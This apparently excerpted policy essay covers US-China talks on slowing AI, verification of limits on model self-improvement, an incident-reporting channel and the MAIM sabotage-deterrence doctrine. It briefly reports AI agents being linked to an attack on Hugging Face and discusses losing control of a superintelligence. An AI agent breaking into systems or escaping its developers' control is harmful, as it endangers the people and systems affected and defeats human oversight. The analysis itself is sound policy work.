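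Negotiators therefore face a trade-off. They could limit chips, electricity or the size of training runs, which inspectors can measure at least roughly. But better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, and Amodei concedes that companies could game limits on inputs. Negotiators could instead limit self-improvement directly. That would target the danger, but inspectors would need to see which models are doing which research.

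Inspectors inside a lab could check a waiting period fairly easily, because records of computer use should show whether a new model was working on its successors. Evaluators like METR's could do this in America, but it is much less certain that they could do it in China, or that Chinese inspectors could do it in California. Anthropic won't let even METR see how its models are designed, and either government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Inspectors from neutral countries might be more acceptable. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a United Nations process to design verification, and an international body with authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

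Verification may not have to be perfect. Suppose that an agreement halves the pace of AI research and that a country can hide a tenth of its computing power. If progress were proportional to computing power, the secret project would move at a tenth of the normal pace, a fifth as fast as the legal ones, so there would be little point in cheating. Under a full halt, the same project would be the only one making progress. It would need ten years to make a normal year's progress, which would give inspectors time to find it, but the prospect of getting ahead would make the wait worthwhile for the cheater. Cheating inside legal datacentres is a harder problem, because a country has far more chips there.

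The two governments have so far agreed to something much more modest. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American statement called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese one called it the AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed both statements, neither of which mentions slowing down.

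The incident channel will need work before it is useful. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into systems in either country could be one trigger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

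The next exchange was due by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the work had begun and he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced any result, so the talks are not yet evidence that an agreement on pace is possible, but they weaken the claim that the two countries can't discuss the danger at all. They could also make a later agreement more likely if one side concludes from an incident report that the other has good reason to be afraid.

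### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments may be able to deter each other even if they can't trust each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one country makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage should deter any country from trying.

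MAIM is based on the same fear of domination as *The Manhattan Trap*, and on the fear that the leader might lose control of its superintelligence. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack power supplies, and finally launch missiles at datacentres. Katzke and Futerman treat such attacks as a reason not to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that the threat exists, and want governments to manage it so that it keeps the peace.

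MAIM requires each country to know roughly what the others are building, to be able to damage it and to make its threats believable, but it doesn't require a treaty, inspectors or goodwill. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments spell out how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want datacentres built far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

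Intelligence agencies would have to detect a bid for superintelligence, and they might miss the crucial moment. Nuclear deterrence has a clear line, the use of a nuclear weapon, but a bid for superintelligence could look like ordinary research until quite late. Even OpenAI took about a week to connect its own agents with the July attack on Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence service would have less information and perhaps less time. It might mistake a product launch for a bid for superintelligence and start a war, or act only after the model's weights had been copied to several places.

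The threat could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to deter. A government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its datacentres, bury them or spread its training across many sites, all of which make inspection harder. MAIM also might not prevent an accident in an ordinary commercial project that no rival had thought worth attacking.

MAIM is still a problem for a safety-minded lab that wants to race, because the long lead such a lab seeks would provoke an attack. Sabotage is probably a poor substitute for an agreement, but it could help enforce one. A government that knew its rivals might attack a suspicious datacentre would have a strong reason to let inspectors in.
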